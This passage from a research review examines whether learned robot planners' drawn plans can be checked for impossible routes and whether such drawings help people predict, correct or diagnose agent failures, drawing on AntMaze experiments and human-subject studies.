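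With the evaluator, agents pursued unreachable targets less often and did better in new layouts. Zhao and colleagues plot these results over 20 training runs and call the reduction significant. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but neither their paper nor Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers the same experiments in more detail, gives the size of the reduction.

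### How well detection works in 2026

Better numbers exist for plans that cross walls. Lee, Luo and colleagues tested a newer version of the restoration gap on 100 CompDiffuser plans from each of two giant mazes. Their team includes two of the three researchers who developed the original. The new score is the sum of how badly the network reconstructs a plan after noise is added and how much neighbouring segments differ where they overlap.

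In the ant maze, a randomly chosen wall-crossing plan had a 92% chance of scoring worse than a randomly chosen valid one. In a maze with a simple point robot, the figure was 85%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers also sorted the plans by score and counted the valid ones in each fifth:

| Plans, from best score to worst | Valid in the ant maze | Valid in the point maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 95% | 95% |
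| Second fifth | 70% | 75% |
| Middle fifth | 25% | 50% |
| Fourth fifth | 10% | 25% |
| Worst fifth | 5% | 15% |

If a checker rejects the worst three fifths of the plans in the ant maze, it catches 52 of the 59 that cross walls and wrongly rejects 8 of the 41 valid ones. About 83% of the accepted plans are valid, compared with 41% without the checker. The planner must then produce an average of 2.5 plans for each one it uses.

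The measure that best detects impossible plans may not be the best one for steering the planner. In the ant maze, disagreement between segments detected wall crossings better than reconstruction error did, although neighbouring segments can agree perfectly on a route through a wall. When Lee, Luo and colleagues used each measure alone to steer the planner, ants reached the goal in 56% of runs with disagreement and 79% with reconstruction error.

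Checking each segment separately isn't enough either. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) looked at plans in which every original segment stayed clear of the walls. After CompDiffuser joined the segments, 27.5% of these plans crossed a wall in the giant ant maze and 31.1% in the point maze. The paper's own method reduced these figures to 3.7% and 6.2%.

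When a map is available, conventional planners still produce feasible routes far more often than learned ones. On the cluttered maps in *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026), the best learned planner produced feasible routes 65.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a combination of explicit search and optimisation.

### When most alarms are false

A checker can identify every wall crossing correctly and still stop many runs that would have succeeded. Suppose 820 of 1,000 ants would reach the goal, close to the Planning Transformer's success rate in the large maze, and each run involves 40 plans. Suppose also that 90% of failing runs include at least one plan with a keypoint in a wall, and that 2% of the plans in successful runs have one. These two percentages are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

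If the bad plans in successful runs occur independently, the chance that a run contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 55\%$$

A checker that stops the ant at the first such keypoint ends 162 runs that would have failed and about 454 that would have succeeded. Only 26% of its alarms are correct, and the share of runs that reach the goal drops from 82% to 37%.

Bad plans probably come in groups, since an ant that has barely moved will get much the same plan again. If they come five in a row, a run has about eight independent chances to go wrong instead of 40. The table includes this case and a stricter rule, which raises an alarm only if the ant has also made no progress for 50 steps. The stricter rule is assumed to flag 3% of successful runs and 80% of failing ones.

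| Rule | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any keypoint in a wall, independent plans | 454 | 162 | 26% |
| Any keypoint in a wall, five bad plans in a row | 122 | 162 | 57% |
| Keypoint in a wall and no progress | 25 | 144 | 85% |

The stricter rule is much more accurate, but it works by waiting until the ant is already stuck, which loses most of the advance warning that Clinton and Lieck hoped for.

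In CompDiffuser's tests in the giant ant maze, 67% of ants reached the goal but only 41% of the sampled plans were valid, so probably at least 26 of every 100 ants started with a wall-crossing plan and still arrived. Those ants could replan. Lee, Luo and colleagues found that only 29% arrived without replanning. A wall-crossing plan is therefore a more serious warning for an agent that can't replace it.

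How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an agent practises on imagined moves, and the evaluator discards a move if it gives the predicted next state less than a 5% chance of being reachable in one step. A false alarm there wastes one practice example. For a planner that can quickly generate another route, a false alarm wastes some computing time. Wrongly stopping a robot halfway through a delivery does much more harm, so a checker that can stop the robot needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

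### Impossible plans and harmful ones

All these checkers test whether a plan, or part of one, is possible. This doesn't determine whether the agent will fail, since an ant can freeze with a good plan or succeed after a bad one. The feasibility evaluator comes closest to predicting failure because its estimate depends on what the particular agent can do, but it assesses one target at a time rather than the whole run.

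A plan that is physically possible can still be harmful. A delivery robot's shortest route might take it through a hospital ward at night without touching a wall, and every checker described here could pass that plan. To catch it, someone has to specify where the robot may not go. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (2026) includes such a test, with forbidden areas inside a maze's corridors. The nine earlier methods in its comparison enforce the forbidden areas but rely on the learned planner to avoid the walls. They apply the restrictions only at the planned positions, so none guarantees that the path between them is safe.

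Even a route through a forbidden area doesn't show that the agent intends harm. The planner may have no information about the restriction, and a list of positions doesn't show why the agent chose that route. Zhao argues that rejecting bad targets also reduces goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Rejecting targets can help when the wrong goal is impossible to reach. But the agent trained to find cheese that kept walking to the top right corner could reach that corner, so a feasibility evaluator would have accepted its target.

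A safeguard that checks plans also works only if the agent follows them. If the Planning Transformer's actions depend only weakly on its plan, the ant could take a forbidden route even though the planned route was harmless and passed the check.

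## What people can do with a drawn plan

Clinton and Lieck offered their plan drawings as an aid to interpretation but didn't test the drawings on readers. No published study seems to have shown people the plans of a sequence-model agent in a maze. The closest evidence comes from studies of other robots and other kinds of explanation.

Two studies come fairly close. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) showed 60 people the subgoals of an agent that had to pick up a key and go through a door to reach its goal in a grid world. Participants could see only the three-by-three squares in front of the agent, and the experiment tested whether the subgoals helped them understand how it would get from its current state to a later one. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) used a 20-by-20 maze. Participants memorised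 a simple rule for moving through the maze, which served as a comparison for the agent's behaviour. The second study's explanations covered the agent's general policy and didn't show a planned route.

### Predicting where a robot will go

People can judge a robot's planned movement better when they see it drawn where the robot will move. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways. With a headset, they saw the planned arm positions overlaid on the real table. With a monitor, they saw the same positions in a 3D model that they could turn with a mouse. Without a display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

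| Display | Correct answers | Sensitivity ($d'$) | "I could accurately predict collisions" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 5.28 |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 3.38 |
| None | 60% | 0.82 | 4.06 |

Sensitivity corrects for people who answer "collision" most of the time. It is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of real collisions a person spotted, $F$ is the share of safe movements they wrongly called collisions, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve.

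The headset was clearly better than the monitor, but the monitor was not significantly better than no display. Everyone did the task without a display first, so practice could explain some of the improvement with either display. The comparison between headset and monitor is more reliable because Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of the two. They report that the headset cut the time per answer by 62%, but their averages, 11.95 seconds with the headset and 19.39 with the monitor, give 38%. The 62% seems to be how much longer people took with the monitor.

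The monitor's poor result may not apply to plan drawings in AntMaze, even though they normally appear on a screen. Participants complained mostly about having to steer a virtual camera around a 3D scene, and a flat map of a maze doesn't need a camera.

A more serious problem is that the arm didn't move when people used the headset or the monitor. The correct answer depended only on the displayed plan, so the plan could not be wrong. Suppose the arm had moved, and in 30% of cases had hit the blocks when its plan missed them or missed them when its plan hit. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the arm's, 76% accuracy about the plan would become

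$$0.76 \times 0.7 + 0.24 \times 0.3 \approx 60\%$$

accuracy about the arm, which is what people managed with no display at all. Nobody has measured how often an ant departs from its plan in this way.

In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Wei (2019) summarises a 2018 experiment in which Michael Walker and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder used a real, moving robot. Sixty people, in five equal groups, had eight minutes to make as many strings of beads as they could at workstations they shared with a drone. When the drone came to their station, they had to move at least two metres away and wait. Everyone wore a headset, but one group saw nothing extra in it.

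The most successful display, NavPoints, looked a lot like a plan drawing, with spheres at the drone's next destinations and lines joining them. People with NavPoints worked significantly more efficiently than those with no display, and it also made the drone's intentions clearest. Two simpler displays also improved efficiency: an arrow that flew ahead of the drone, and a giant eye that looked towards the next destination.

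NavPoints also had timers above each sphere that showed when the drone would arrive and leave. An AntMaze plan with keypoints spaced by distance has no such times, so a person working near the ant could see where it was going but not when to get out of the way. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, which reprints an interview with Daniel Szafir from the Boulder team, describes the arrow as tracing the exact path the drone would take some seconds later. The benefit therefore depended on the drone keeping to its plan.

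In *Seeing Thru Walls*, a smaller study, Gu and colleagues (2021) had 18 people fetch objects near a T-junction while a robot moved out of sight. A headset showed the robot's position and an arrow for its planned direction. People felt safer and the task went more efficiently, although some of the benefit presumably came from knowing where the robot was.

### Correcting the path

If a person can edit a plan and the robot follows the edit, the drawing is useful even if it explains nothing. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot-arm model that works this way. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model first estimates the scene's depth, then predicts a path for the gripper as up to five points on the image, and finally predicts the arm's movements. A user who doesn't like the path can draw another on the image.

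To test this, the team put a clean bowl and a dirty bowl on a table and gave an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the bowl". When MolmoAct chose one bowl, the user tried to redirect it to the other, either by drawing a path or by rewording the instruction. The team also tried rewording with another robot model, π0-FAST. These are the results of 15 trials of each kind, counted from the individual scores:

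| How the user redirected the robot | Headed for the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path, MolmoAct | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| New wording, MolmoAct | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| New wording, π0-FAST | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Lee, Duan and colleagues report a 75% success rate for drawn paths, but this is an average progress score that gives half a point for heading in the right direction. The robot lifted the correct bowl in fewer than half of the trials. The figure of 14 out of 15 is more relevant to whether a drawn path changes what the robot does, and it is impressive. The scores measure only which bowl the robot went to and what it did there, not how closely the gripper followed the line.

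The wording trials were also a somewhat unfair test of language. Participants could change only the verb, noun and adjectives, and some of their instructions, such as "pick up the bowl further", were hard to interpret.

The result shows less about MolmoAct's own paths than it might seem to. When the model plans for itself, it predicts depth $d$, then the path $\tau$, then the action $a$, from the image $I$ and the instruction $T$:

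$$p(d, \tau, a \mid I, T) = p(d \mid I, T)\; p(\tau \mid I, T, d)\; p(a \mid I, T, d, \tau)$$

When a user draws a path $\tau'$, the model receives an image with the line painted on it, and predicts the action directly:

$$p(a \mid I \oplus \tau', T)$$

MolmoAct learned to follow a user's line from separate training examples, and it skips its own depth and path predictions when it does so. The robot could therefore follow a user's line very well even if the paths it predicts for itself have little effect on its movements. To test that, someone would have to overwrite $\tau$ in the first formula. MolmoAct usually follows a line's left-right and up-down course in the image, but without the depth estimate it moves imprecisely towards or away from the camera.

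The Planning Transformer would be simpler to edit, because a user's keypoints could replace the network's own and a drawing of a flat maze loses no depth information. For MolmoAct's bowl task, the team recorded extra demonstrations that reached the same bowl by unusual paths, so that the model could learn to connect different lines with different movements. AntMaze recordings might need similar variety, since recordings with only one common route between two places might not teach a network to follow a user who prefers another.

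### Finding the reason for a failure

Clinton and Lieck's strongest claim was about diagnosis. The most relevant study is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), who asked 70 people why an agent in a Minecraft-like world had failed to make coffee. The researchers had caused each failure by moving, blocking or removing an object, so they knew the right answer. Participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from two lists of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

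All participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image showing how the world would have needed to be for the agent to act correctly. These participants understood the failures significantly better than the others, and reported less mental effort and more trust in the agent.

This is good evidence that a picture can help with diagnosis, but Singh and colleagues' images show an alternative to the current situation in which the agent would have done the right thing, whereas a plan drawing shows the future the agent predicts. For an ant that has frozen at a wall, an image like theirs might show the ant at the same spot with its legs in a normal position. That would suggest that posture is the cause, which a map of keypoints can't do. It would be easy to check by putting the simulated ant in that posture and seeing if it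 walks.

Explanations of an agent's future behaviour are not always easy to use. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then gave 100 people an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which goal that agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

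| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map of what most influenced the agent | 22.5% |

The best explanation was a recording of actual behaviour. The reward forecast did better than guessing mainly because only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, which made its goal easier to identify. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time on average. With heat maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

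In AntMaze, everyone already knows the goal, so these percentages don't apply to plan drawings. But the study suggests that researchers could compare a drawn plan with a few videos of the same ant approaching the same corner, which is a harder test than comparing the plan with no explanation at all. If the videos work as well, the plan adds little for a human reader, even if it improves a trained network's predictions, as MuZero's plans did in Sokoban.

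### Testing the story behind a picture

People often use a picture of an agent's internals to explain its behavior without checking whether the explanation is true. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, documented this for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choices. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. Forty of the claims explained what an agent had learned or why it behaved as it did, but only three came with further experimental evidence, and one of those three relied on more saliency maps.

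Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind, including one from the game Breakout. The player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through them. Saliency maps are often bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. When they shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel became less bright on the left and brighter on the right, and moving the ball and paddle along with it didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended at least partly on the tunnel's location, whether or not the agent was aiming at anything.

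In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score in different ways hurt the agent's play by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same.

Some claims in the survey were too vague to test at all. One said that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could ever show that to be false. Clinton and Lieck's statement that their model "incorrectly inferred" a route through the wall has the same weakness. Atrey and colleagues recommend restating such claims in three parts: what the picture shows, what the agent has learned, and what it does as a result. For the stuck ant, that gives:

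*The plan crosses the wall, because the network has learned that there is a passage there, so the ant walks to that spot and keeps pushing against the wall.*

The Planning Transformer receives no map, so its plan from a given state would stay the same wherever the wall was. Copying the Breakout test by moving the wall would therefore be uninformative. The researcher should instead change the network's inputs, which are the ant's state and the goal.

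Suppose a thin wall runs along y = 0 between two corridors, the drawn plan crosses it at x = 6, and the only real opening is at x = 21. If the network has learned that there is a passage at x = 6, then:

- an ant at (3, 1) with its goal at (3, −1) should get a plan that crosses near x = 6;
- an ant that starts at (3, −1) and has to reach (3, 1) should get a plan that crosses near the same place in the other direction;
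- an ant at (20, 1) with its goal at (20, −1) should get a plan that uses the real opening.

If the crossing appears from only one starting point, or shifts along the wall when the starting point changes, a learned passage is a poor explanation for it.

Removing the wall would test the last part of the claim. The researcher could restart the simulation from the moment the ant got stuck, with a gap in the wall where the plan crosses it. An ant that was trying to follow its plan should walk through the gap, while one that had frozen should stay where it is. But removing the wall might also free a trapped leg. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, because it changes more than the experimenter intended. As a control, the researcher could leave the wall in place and move the ant back a few centimetres. If it walks up to the same spot and gets stuck again, a mistaken route becomes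 a more likely explanation.

Researchers now run similar tests on self-driving models. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a car that changes lanes and cites a fallen tree as the reason. If that is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the image. They built a set of edited scenes to test models this way. They also trained a model to give reasons that fit both the scene and its driving, and it was 1.6 times as responsive to the edited scenes as a leading model.

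### Trust in a convincing picture

A plan drawing could do harm if it made people more confident in a wrong diagnosis. Existing studies give some reason for concern, although no experiment seems to have measured whether people's trust increases when they see a convincing but wrong plan.

Towers and colleagues found that people were often highly overconfident about the agents' goals. Their accuracy did not correlate with how well they thought they understood an explanation or how easy they found the task. More confident answers were more often correct when people saw videos, but less often correct when they saw descriptions of the next action. Asking users whether they find plan drawings helpful would therefore be a poor way to evaluate the drawings.

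Trust also rose in Singh and colleagues' experiment, even though the agent failed in every scenario participants saw. The increase could be reasonable, since someone who understands why an agent fails may know when to rely on it. But the images were meant to be accurate, so the study can't show whether inaccurate ones would also have raised trust.

Foutter and colleagues show that a convincing account can easily be a poor guide to performance. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning, and had an annotator judge whether each version's stated reasons matched the scene. The later version often predicted better trajectories even where its reasons were no better, and sometimes where they were worse. The researchers also point out that stated reasons, like a drawn plan, can fit the behaviour perfectly without having caused it.

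In another part of the MolmoAct study, participants compared paths that several models had drawn on photographs from the internet, and preferred MolmoAct's. No robot followed these paths, so the votes measure only whether a path looks right for the instruction.

A direct test in AntMaze could use failures that researchers cause themselves, by putting some ants in unfamiliar postures and misdirecting others. One group would watch videos of the failures. A second group would also see the ant's actual plans, and a third would see wall-crossing plans from other runs. Everyone would say whether a bad route or a frozen posture caused each failure, and rate their confidence.

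Suppose 60 of 100 failures are freezes, and every drawing in the third group shows a plan through a wall. Someone who blames the route every time would be right in only 40 cases. If the borrowed plans raised people's confidence as much as the real ones did but lowered their accuracy, people would be convinced by the drawings without learning why the agent failed.
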